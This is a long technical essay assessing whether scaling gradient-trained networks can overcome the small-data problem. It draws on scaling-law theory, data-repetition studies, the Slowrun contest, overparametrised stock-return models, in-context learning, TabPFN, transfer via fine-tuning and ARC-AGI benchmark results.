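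The data term fits less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The corrected Chinchilla constants show the same pattern. With a at 0.348, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* also describes a rival model in which the two exponents are equal, which would put the data exponent at 0.348, much closer to the fitted value. The rival model assumes a common refinement of gradient descent that takes full-sized steps even where the signal is weak, so networks learn rare skills faster. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the account of Michaud and colleagues as a special case of a model in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. It also describes conditions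 under which the loss depends on how finely a network can approximate the data as a whole, rather than on the frequencies of skills.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares scaling to astronomy, with parameters corresponding to a telescope's aperture and training data to its exposure time. A wider aperture or a longer exposure resolves finer features. On any of these accounts, scaling lets models learn finer and rarer structure, and the dispute is about how many resources this takes.

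How much larger a model must be to improve by a factor of two depends greatly on how one measures improvement. In six models from Pythia, an openly available family of language models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as N^(-0.083), so halving it would take about 4,000 times as many parameters. But that exponent appears to come from a fit to the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, which separate out that part as the floor E, halving the loss due to limited model size takes only about 7 times as many parameters. If one counts skills instead of loss, then on this theory a network twice the size learns twice as many.

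For a small-data problem, the relevant quantity is the amount of data needed to learn one particular skill. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and is useful once in a billion tokens, the network needs a trillion tokens. If all the text in the world contains only ten examples, the network never learns the skill, however large it is. This is lsusr's objection in mathematical form, and it follows from the assumptions. It depends on the assumption that every skill needs its own examples, which Michaud and colleagues themselves doubt. They suggest that skills may build on one another. A network that already had the parts of a rare skill might need very few examples to put them together.

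### When the world changes

In the leading-digit sequence from *Small Data*, the running average swings between about 0.51 and 0.78. Each time the numbers gain a digit, a new cycle begins that is ten times as long as the last. The swings never shrink, because there are nine times as many numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 as there are before them, and the same is true of every later cycle.

The average never settles, but someone who checked it only at 9, 99, 999 and 9,999 would get five ninths every time and could reasonably conclude that it had settled.

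A learner with the right hypothesis, that odd first digits score 1 and even ones 0, still predicts every term perfectly. Even a learner that always repeats the last score makes only 48 mistakes in the first million numbers. The assumption that there is a fixed rate to estimate is false, and testing it against past data would show this quite quickly.

A harder version of lsusr's example would stop the record at 99 and compare the rule "is the first digit odd?" with the rule "is the tens digit odd?" (using the only digit when there is just one). The two rules agree on every number up to 99, so both are perfect on the training data and on any held-out sample from the same range. From 100 to 999, the first rule remains perfect and the second is right half the time. Validation on numbers up to 99 can't separate the rules, so the choice depends entirely on which one the learner favoured to begin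 with. This is the clearest case for step 3, and it doesn't require extreme outcomes, only future data that differ from past data in a way that affects one rule's accuracy and not the other's.

### The same limits bind brains

The main objection to step 3 is that it applies to any learner, not just gradient descent. Anyone who had seen only the numbers up to 99 would have the same lack of evidence for choosing between the two rules.

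The limit on estimating averages is just as general. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the second also has a disaster with a monthly probability of 1 in 240 and a loss of 112, in units where the smallest ordinary loss is 1. The disaster raises the average monthly loss by 112/240, or about 0.47. But 37% of all 240-month records from the second world contain no disaster, and no learner, biological or artificial, can distinguish those records from records of the first world. The same construction works for a record of any length n. If the disaster has a probability of 1 in n and a loss of n^(1/α), the averages differ by n^(-(1-1/α)), which is the error rate of the Pareto example. So no method can improve on this slow rate in general without more information about the distribution.

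Feldman's theorem applies to every learning algorithm, including the Bayesian reasoner that lsusr expects to replace neural networks. The best possible learner in Feldman's model is itself Bayesian. It memorises what it has seen and gives the most probable label to everything else, and in the numerical example it still gets 15% wrong.

A learner can get around all these limits only by knowing something that the data at hand does not contain. Under Feldman's theorem, the best possible error can fall if the labels of different categories are related and the learner knows how. A learner that knows losses follow a Pareto distribution only has to estimate the index, and every loss helps with that, including the small ones. From 240 losses with a true index of 1.16, the estimate will usually fall between 1.09 and 1.23. This puts the average loss between about 5 and 12, when the truth is 7.25. The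 range is wide, but the error halves with every fourfold increase in data, compared with every 150-fold increase for a learner that doesn't know the distribution. If losses do not follow that distribution, the estimate may be badly wrong.

The extra knowledge may come from long experience with other losses of the same kind, which is what lsusr's appeal to transfer learning amounts to. Someone can foresee a banking crisis without computing its frequency from a long series of identical crises, because they know how frightened lenders behave and can see that several banks have borrowed too much.

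Where step 3 holds, then, it holds for every learner. It is an objection to scaling in particular only if we also assume that gradient-trained networks can't learn the missing structure from other data, whether they apply that structure through their trained parameters or by working from examples in a prompt.

The theory of Michaud and colleagues suggests when training on more text could help a network predict rare events. Very little of the world's text is about any particular bank run, epidemic or flood, but text about rare and surprising events in general is common. If understanding some of these events helps to predict the next, that skill is often useful, and a network should learn it fairly early. If each event can be understood only from its own few precedents, more text about everything else won't help.

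## Whether a large model can learn from little data

When an event has only a few precedents, a network has to learn from those few. lsusr's 2021 post gives a reason to think that large networks can't. It states that the information in the training data must exceed the model's complexity, measured by the number of independent parameters. If that were right, larger networks would need more data, and scaling would make the small-data problem worse.

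The claim that a large model cannot learn from little data is false if taken literally. A commenter pointed out that neural networks typically have more parameters than there are numbers in their training data. They avoid overfitting (learning accidents of the training data that won't recur) through methods such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest in training language models on little text, networks with 1.8 billion parameters learned from 100 million tokens. At a loss of about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token, that text contains at most about 430 million bits of information, or a quarter of a bit per parameter. Yet these networks predict new text far better than ordinary networks trained on the same amount.

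lsusr replied that early stopping lowers a network's "effective" complexity below the information in the data. The commenter had already remarked that this defence verges on tautology, and that seems right. A trained network's parameters are the output of a program that takes in the data and a random seed. They can't contain more information than the data, the program and the seed together, and the last two are short. In this sense every trained network roughly satisfies lsusr's condition, including one with a trillion parameters, so the condition sets no limit on size.

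The remaining objection is about efficiency. lsusr classifies methods like early stopping as data-inefficient and separates them from Bayesian learning. Only experiments can show how much data these methods waste, and whether more computing power reduces the waste.

### Fitting more parameters than points

Suppose a model with two parameters predicts an outcome as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and is trained on a single data point with inputs (2, 1) and outcome 5. Any parameters with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit the point perfectly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (100, -195). Gradient descent starting from zero ends at (2, 1), because each step changes the two parameters in proportion to the inputs and so keeps them in the ratio 2 to 1.

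Gradient descent chose (2, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Researchers call this preference for small parameters implicit regularisation because it comes from the training procedure itself, without anyone specifying it. Weight decay is an explicit version that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Small parameters make predictions steadier. If x₁ rises from 2 to 2.1, the prediction rises by 0.2 with the parameters (2, 1) and by 10 with (100, -195). Steadier predictions can still be wrong, because gradient descent chooses (2, 1) even if the true parameters are (0, 5).

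A slightly larger example shows what happens as a model grows. Suppose an outcome depends on 40 independent, normally distributed inputs. Two of them account for half of its variance, and the other 38 share the rest equally. A learner sees 20 examples and uses only some of the inputs, starting with the two important ones. It picks the best fit, or the one with the smallest parameters if several are perfect. Its expected squared error on new cases, as a multiple of the outcome's variance, is:

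| Inputs used | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The error falls, rises steeply as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. With about 20 parameters, a perfect or near-perfect fit is barely possible and usually needs huge parameters that cancel one another out. With 40, many perfect fits exist, and the one with the smallest parameters is much less extreme. lsusr's rule describes the left half of the table.

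The 40-input model does well because its extra inputs are relevant. Adding 360 irrelevant inputs raises the error to 0.95, hardly better than always predicting the average. So having more parameters than data points does no harm in itself, but the learner's inductive bias has to suit the problem, as with lsusr's priors.

### Training on 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a language model can do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. The motivation was that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3%. The researchers limited the training text to 200 million tokens, one seven-thousandth of the amount used to train Chinchilla.

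The team first tried the standard recipe for scarce data, which is to repeat the data and enlarge the network. With too many epochs, or passes through the data, the loss on held-out text started to rise. Larger networks hardly helped. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when the team chose the best number of epochs for each. The lowest loss from this recipe was 3.75.

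Much stronger weight decay fixed the overfitting. The usual setting is 0.1, and the best setting for the two largest networks was 3.2, over 30 times higher. Once the team tuned weight decay together with the number of epochs and the size of gradient descent's steps, the loss fell steadily as networks grew:

$$L \approx 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This agrees with the theory of double descent, in which the right amount of regularisation removes the hump. It also means that size soon stops mattering. An infinitely large network would reach 3.43, and by this formula one with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that.

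The team got even better results by training several networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their data, then averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks beat 3.43, the limit for a single network of any size. One explanation, which the team takes from earlier theoretical work, is that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, and different networks learn different ones. Surprisingly, the best members for a large ensemble were more overfitted than the best single network, having been trained for about twice as many epochs with about half the weight decay.

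The estimated loss for an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large networks was 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. That estimate is an extrapolation based on another extrapolation. The best ensemble the team trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. The best single network did as well as the recipe would with 2.09 times as much.

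The saving in data also seems to be a constant factor. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the loss curves for all the recipes had nearly the same exponent (0.23 to 0.24) and nearly the same floor. With an exponent that low, using data five times as efficiently removes only about a third of the loss that comes from having limited data.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a technique called distillation can preserve most of its benefit in a smaller model. In one experiment, eight 300-million-parameter networks generated text, and a single new network of the same size, trained on that text mixed with the original, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The gains also carried over to tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, where the best ensemble beat the best unregularised model by about 9% on average.

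The paper's most dramatic figure is a 17.5-fold reduction in the mathematical text needed for training. The team trained eight copies of Meta's existing Llama 3.2 3B model on 4 billion tokens. Together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The 17.5-fold figure overstates the effect of repetition and ensembles, because some of the gain came from using smaller batches of examples at each step, and the comparison model was trained without that improvement.

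### The Slowrun

The research group Q Labs opened a contest in February 2026, building on the work of Kim and colleagues. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The first entry, a heavily regularised network with 2.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 3.402.

On March 19, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth as much data. Each network after the first learned partly from the predictions of the one before it. The networks also ran their input through some of the middle layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters.

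By June the figure was 12.9. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained in short cycles instead of training every ensemble member from scratch. Each cycle begins with large steps that push the network away from its current solution and ends with small steps that let it settle into another, at which point a copy is saved. They used a small held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final prediction. Five training runs produced 480 copies over 960 epochs in total, and the loss reached 2.987.

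Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian procedure that averages over every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight, inspired this method. lsusr expects a Bayesian reasoner to replace gradient descent, but one of the most data-efficient results in this line of work uses gradient descent to build a crude imitation of that reasoner. The method still relies on historical validation, because the weights depend on success with past text.

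Slowrun's tenfold gain in data efficiency can't be compared directly with the 5.17-fold gain of Kim and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeated the data as often as was useful. Slowrun's baseline is a set of small, simple models called nanochat. Against that baseline, the 1.8-billion-parameter network is 2.3 times as data-efficient after one epoch and 4.0 times after four, so much of the tenfold gain was available without an ensemble.

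Slowrun has separate tracks for different amounts of compute, so it also shows roughly how much extra compute helps. These were the records in early May 2026, converted to equivalent data using the reference losses from Mandal and colleagues. A machine-hour is one hour on a computer with eight H100 chips.

| Time limit | Machine-hours used | Loss | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 3.332 | 440 million tokens |
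| 1 hour | 1 | 3.195 | 610 million tokens |
| 2 hours | 2 | 3.144 | 750 million tokens |
| Effectively none | 272 | 3.001 | 1.21 billion tokens |

Between the top and bottom rows, compute rises about 1,100-fold and equivalent data rises 2.7-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore corresponds to about 1.4 times as much equivalent data. The entries differ in design as well as compute, so this is only a rough rate. If it held, a hundredfold data saving would take more than two million times the compute of the 272-hour entry.

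lsusr's post asserts that the data efficiency of a particular algorithm is constant, and recommends searching for better ones. The first part is wrong, though the table shows how slowly compute improves matters. The recommendation looks good. In two months the record on the one-hour track went from the equivalent of about 390 million tokens to 610 million, with only a quarter more training time. Better designs achieved in that time what would have taken about 25 times as much compute at the rate above.

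### How often data can be repeated

All these methods rely on repetition, which has diminishing returns. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same data for about four epochs was nearly as good as training on fresh data. Useful gains continued to roughly 16 epochs and ended by 40, according to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

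Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how text loses value with repetition by training matching models on repeated and on fresh text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs, on average, in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

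The extra loss from repeating data was almost proportional to

$$\frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. A larger network therefore pays more for each repetition. With 500 million different tokens, the best predicted run has only 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, within the range tested, spending more compute on either makes the loss worse.

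Here too the amount of data seems to limit the useful size of the model, as in lsusr's rule, but the limit depends on the training recipe, and Chai and Xiong used only one. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. In their simplest formula the penalty is proportional to network size, so a network trained with the higher weight decay could be about three times as large for the same penalty.

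Even so, the damage in their experiments grew faster than the number of repetitions, and newer forms of regularisation have brought modest gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token with parts of the preceding text hidden at random. They estimate that this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much data.

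### Twelve months of stock returns

A hundred million tokens is little text for a language model but far more data than the record of a fund that trades once a month. The most relevant evidence for lsusr's example comes from finance, where *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones do.

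They started with 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices and the previous month's return. To make a new feature, they added the variables together with random weights and took the sine or cosine of the result. They made up to 12,000 features this way and fitted a parameter to each, using as few as twelve months of US stock market returns. The model then forecast the next month's return, and the forecast determined how much to invest. Each month they moved the window forward and fitted the parameters again.

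The strategy did well on months outside the training window, even with a thousand parameters per observation and no explicit regularisation. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same procedure, notes that the benefits of adding features faded beyond about 50 per observation.

Commenting on an early version in *Discussion*, Kaniel (2022) noted that the strategy's predictions were sometimes far less accurate than a constant guess, although its Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, was positive throughout. For example, if every forecast is ten times too large, the errors are huge, but the investor still buys more in the right months, and multiplying every position by ten leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

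If the model had really learned this from twelve months of data, it would be a remarkable answer to lsusr. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that it learned almost nothing. When a model like this has more parameters than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to the current month's. (In the two-parameter example, likewise, the prediction for any new inputs is the old outcome, 5, multiplied by a measure of their similarity to (2, 1).)

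Variables such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar and get the most weight. The result is a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen. When the variables become volatile, all the past months look less similar, so the strategy takes smaller positions. The twelve returns have no influence on the weights, so the model can't learn from them whether gains tend to follow gains or losses. It assumes momentum, and momentum of this kind happened to be profitable in the historical data.

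Nagel tested this by altering the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The strategy still followed momentum and performed badly. Nagel also scrambled the predictors in a way that removed most of their information about future returns but kept their slow movement and their changes in volatility. The strategy performed nearly as well as it had with the original predictors. A simple rule, with steadily declining weights on the past twelve returns and smaller positions when the predictors were volatile, accounted for most of the original strategy's abnormal profit.

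This is strong evidence because the reversed returns help distinguish learning from luck. If a model had learned about momentum from the data, its predictions should have changed when the momentum was gone.

Other critics attack different parts of the result. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) adds a constant term to the model and finds that, with strong regularisation, the forecast approaches the historical average return. The strategy then shows no skill beyond that average. Daniel Buncic found that averaging the forecasts from many random sets of features before measuring performance removes the advantage of complexity. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one, so Buncic's simple models were not really simple. This reply is reasonable, and the success of ensembles with language models makes it more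 plausible. But it addresses whether performance rises with complexity, not whether the model learned anything from its twelve months of data.

The case for large models is stronger when there is more data. In *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025), performance improved up to 360,000 factors, but those models learned from many individual stocks as well as many months. Nagel concedes that this may be enough data to extract real information. Even then, the choice among models that fit the data perfectly still matters. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares a method that spreads small weights over all the factors with one that uses only a few, and the sparse method eventually achieves the higher Sharpe ratio.

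On web text, extra compute has cut the data gradient descent needs by a factor of about four compared with a well-tuned baseline, or thirteen compared with a simple one if better designs count too. Extra passes and ensembles help because a hundred million tokens contain many patterns that one network misses the first time. No saving has been demonstrated on twelve monthly returns, which are mostly noise. If monthly returns typically stray 4.5 percentage points from an average of 0.6, the average of twelve has a standard error of 1.3 points. That error is too large to show even whether the true average is positive, and more computation can't reduce it.

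## Learning from a few examples without retraining

If twelve monthly returns contain too little information, a learner needs knowledge from elsewhere. The first commenter on lsusr's 2021 post argues that a large network would get it from earlier training, by gradient descent on an enormous amount of other data. The small problem would then be given to the trained network as input rather than used for further training. If the network has learned a procedure for solving such problems, it can carry out that procedure while processing the input, without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and the input that holds the examples is called the context.

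The commenter expects networks to learn such a procedure because "solving the small data problem is useful for loss". The commenter's example is a web page with a puzzle that lists the numbers 42, 40, 38, 35, 33, 31, 28 and offers five continuations, labelled A to E. The page then gives the answer, so a model trained on the page has to predict a letter.

The numbers fall by 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, so the next two should be 26 and 24, which is option C. A model that misses the pattern can do little better than give each letter a probability of 1/5, for a loss of 1.61, while one that finds it and gives C a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.05. This exact sequence may appear nowhere else in the training data, so a model does better by learning a general method for finding rules in short lists of numbers.

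The benefit is tiny: if one token in a million depends on solving a puzzle like this, the method lowers the average loss by about 1.5 millionths. The commenter concedes this and expects only very large models to learn such methods. But if they do, step 4 of lsusr's argument fails even if gradient descent always needs a lot of data, because the trained model, rather than gradient descent, learns from the small data.

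### How gradient descent can produce Bayesian predictions

The coin example from lsusr's account of priors shows how this could work. Suppose a network trains on a huge number of short records of tosses, each from a different coin, and has to predict the next toss. Half the coins are fair and half have two heads. Of every 1,000 coins, all 500 two-headed ones land heads on their first three tosses, and so do about 62 of the fair ones. In records that start this way, the fourth toss is heads 94.4% of the time, so predicting 94.4% minimises the loss.

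A Bayesian who initially gave a two-headed coin a chance of 1/2 would make the same prediction. If only one training coin in 1,000 had two heads, the best prediction would be 50.4%, again matching the Bayesian answer for that prior. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. The mixture of coins in the training data acts as the prior, and gradient descent favours correct updating because it lowers the loss.

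The same reasoning applies to any collection of tasks. If θ stands for the unknown rule behind a task, D for the examples in the context and x for a new case, the prediction of y with the lowest expected loss is

$$q(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Bayesian inference averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighted by how probable each rule is given the examples. A real network can only approximate this. Gwern calls the approximation "amortized Bayesian inference" because the network does the computationally intensive work of learning to weigh hypotheses once, in training, and reuses what it learned on every later problem.

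If every training coin were fair, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip would still be 50% after twenty heads in a row. A network trained perfectly on those coins could not detect a two-headed coin, because its prior would rule one out.

Networks don't always have such narrow priors. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on examples from varying numbers of linear equations. With few equations in the training set, the transformers behaved as if no others existed. Once there were enough, they could also work out new equations from a few examples, and did so better than an exact Bayesian with only the training equations in its prior. The new equations were still linear, so the experiment shows generalisation to new tasks of a familiar kind.

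### What rare categories contribute

Language models aren't deliberately trained on collections of small tasks, so something about ordinary text must encourage in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated what that might be using 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight labelled pictures and then a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by gradually memorising the labels. But in many sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could look up its label there instead.

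To find out which method a network had learned, the team showed it two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each and arbitrary labels, so memorised labels could not help. Networks did better on this test when more of the training sequences contained repeated characters, and when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600. With more characters, a network sees each one less often, so looking back at the context becomes an easier way to lower the loss than memorising labels.

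Most of the networks that were good at learning from the context were bad at memorising, and vice versa. The exceptions were networks trained on characters whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, roughly as word frequencies do in natural languages. These networks memorised the ten most common characters, though never the rare ones, and could still learn new characters from the context.

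A long tail of categories makes learning harder when each category needs its own examples, but it can also lead a network to learn from a few examples at a time. In this experiment, that ability was little more than matching one picture to another, and some networks lost it with further training. It also depended on the architecture, since recurrent networks of the same size, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance. That fits the broad version of the scaling hypothesis but counts against the idea that any network will work if it is large enough.

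### A network trained on invented tables

TabPFN applies in-context learning to the kind of data lsusr had in mind, small tables of numbers. A typical table has a row for each patient, columns for age, blood pressure and so on, and a final column recording who developed diabetes. The task is to predict that column for new patients. The usual tool has long been gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Users have to fit a new set of trees to every table.

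TabPFN's developers train one network for all tables, almost entirely on synthetic data. A program makes up a random set of causes and effects, generates a table from it, and hides some of the answers. The network receives the rest of the table and predicts the missing answers. After training on a vast number of these tables, it can fill in the answers in a real one without further training. The coin argument also applies to tables. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, this training pushes the network's predictions towards those of a Bayesian whose prior is the table generator.

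The first version, from 2023, could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs, the company that develops the network, says in its technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the September 2026 version can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. That version has 220 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. The company compared it with the main tree methods on TabArena, a collection of 51 real datasets, after tuning each tree method and combining several of its fitted models. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten contests out of eleven.

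| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 36 smallest datasets | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1796 | 1.8 seconds |
| LightGBM | 1404 | 1372 | 417 seconds |
| CatBoost | 1394 | 1349 | 1,346 seconds |
| XGBoost | 1352 | 1311 | 693 seconds |

On the smallest datasets, which have 500 to 10,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5's lead over LightGBM implies that it would win about 92% of the time. Its "training time" is mostly spent processing the examples.

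Prior Labs was testing its own product, and results from elsewhere are less one-sided. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828) and a heart disease dataset (0.901 to 0.885), but the differences were within the margin of error. XGBoost scored clearly higher on two collections of intensive care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

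Where TabPFN-3.5 still trails is also relevant to step 3. On a broader benchmark, Prior Labs found that well-tuned conventional neural networks remained ahead when the test cases came from a later period than the training cases, or from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Some of this gap is due to size, because many of those datasets are large and TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

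lsusr could fairly object that people still supply the prior. Prior Labs' engineers adjusted their generator to produce more tables with many columns and with distinct groups, because real tables have these features. This is one step removed from the hand-built priors of convolutional networks. But the step matters, because nobody wrote the procedure that turns a table into predictions. Gradient descent found it, using no past data from the problems it would later have to solve. In a language model even the prior comes mostly from the text, although people choose the text.

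### Fine-tuning and transfer

Another way to use earlier learning on a small problem is fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on a small new dataset, starting from a pretrained network. In 2021 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much data this saves. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and fitted the formula

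$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \; D_F^{\,0.18} \; N^{0.38}$$

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For a network with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, D_T is about 250 million characters. Pretraining on English therefore makes a million characters of Python go about 250 times as far. The formula applies only when the new data is scarce for the size of the network.

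A network ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much effective data from the same fine-tuning set. This reverses lsusr's rule that more parameters require more data, at least for networks already trained on other data. However, English and Python are fairly close, since programs contain English words and comments. The constants would be different for another pair of subjects, and the saving in data might be very small if the two were unrelated.

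### ARC-AGI: finding a rule from a few grids

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and in 2019 he published the first version of ARC-AGI to measure it. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The test-taker has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, and another to complete a symmetrical pattern. Every task has a different rule, so knowing the answers to old tasks isn't enough.

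Small networks have done surprisingly well on this test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave an award to CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random parameters for every puzzle, runs gradient descent on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the puzzles in the test's first version. CompressARC is a counterexample to the view that gradient descent cannot learn anything useful from a handful of examples. The commenter who replied to lsusr had also assumed that it cannot.

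mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that learns from about 1,000 puzzles together. Training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and the 67 cents cover both training and answering. For the test puzzles it learns from the example pairs but never sees the answers. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. More than half of its success therefore came from what the puzzles have in common.

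The design contributed about as much. The transformer encodes each cell's position in three dimensions, and replacing this with a position in a single long sequence reduced the score to 24%. mvakde also multiplied the training data by recolouring, rotating and reflecting the grids, but regrets having to do so, because it builds in the assumption that these changes leave the rule intact.

*arc tiny transformer models*, a collection of small networks, combines pretraining with fine-tuning at test time. A network with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC before fine-tuning, and 47.75% after fine-tuning on the examples in the test puzzles. Choosing among 128 candidate answers and allowing two guesses also raised the second score, so fine-tuning doesn't account for all of the gain. This approach still relies heavily on pretraining. *Test-time Adaptation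 of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that another small network's usual pretraining processes about 100 times as many examples as the ARC Prize contest's time limit would allow.

The largest models have now nearly solved all three versions. The human results for the first two come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the model scores are those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in ARC Prize's *Results* as of 20 November 2026.

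| Version | What it tests | People | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Finding a rule from a few pairs of grids | 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | At least two people solved every task | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning to play a game without instructions | People can solve every game | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 come within about two points of these scores. Scores on the second version rose quickly. A year earlier, the best entry in the ARC Prize contest, which limits entrants' computing power, scored 24% at 20 cents per task.

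The third version comes closest to measuring how much experience a learner needs. It gives no instructions or worked examples, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying actions. Before launching it, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

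Astra was much more expensive than people. A run over the hidden games cost about $19,000 at its best setting, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished. But the small-data objection is about how many examples a learner needs, not the cost of processing them. On these games, a gradient-trained network needed less experience of the new task than people did, though it had far more training beforehand. This is the best evidence so far against step 4. It doesn't cover long-tailed cases, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize itself says they lack the complexity of the real world.

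### Has the model learned to learn, or learned the test?

mvakde draws a less flattering conclusion from the scores of large language models. When the second version of ARC-AGI came out, models that had done well on the first did badly on it, which they shouldn't have if they had acquired a general ability to find rules. Scores then rose again, but only for models with extensive training after pretraining. Purely pretrained models stayed in single digits. mvakde infers that developers had trained their models on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles, so the models had learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason about new problems in general.

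The third version of ARC-AGI repeated the pattern. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6, which followed in July, scored 92.5% on the second version but only 7.8% on the third.

But some of that second collapse came from the test setup rather than a failure to learn. In the official test, GPT-5.6 lost its reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it grew too long. OpenAI said the model then beat Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so a lack of training on similar games can't explain the difference.

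GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own written notes to rely on, far above GPT-5.6's official score two months earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether this came from better general reasoning or from practice on similar games, because they don't know what OpenAI trained it on. A better test is how models do on a new type of problem before developers have had time to prepare for it. Models did badly when the second and third versions of the benchmark first appeared, while ordinary people managed the new games without special preparation.

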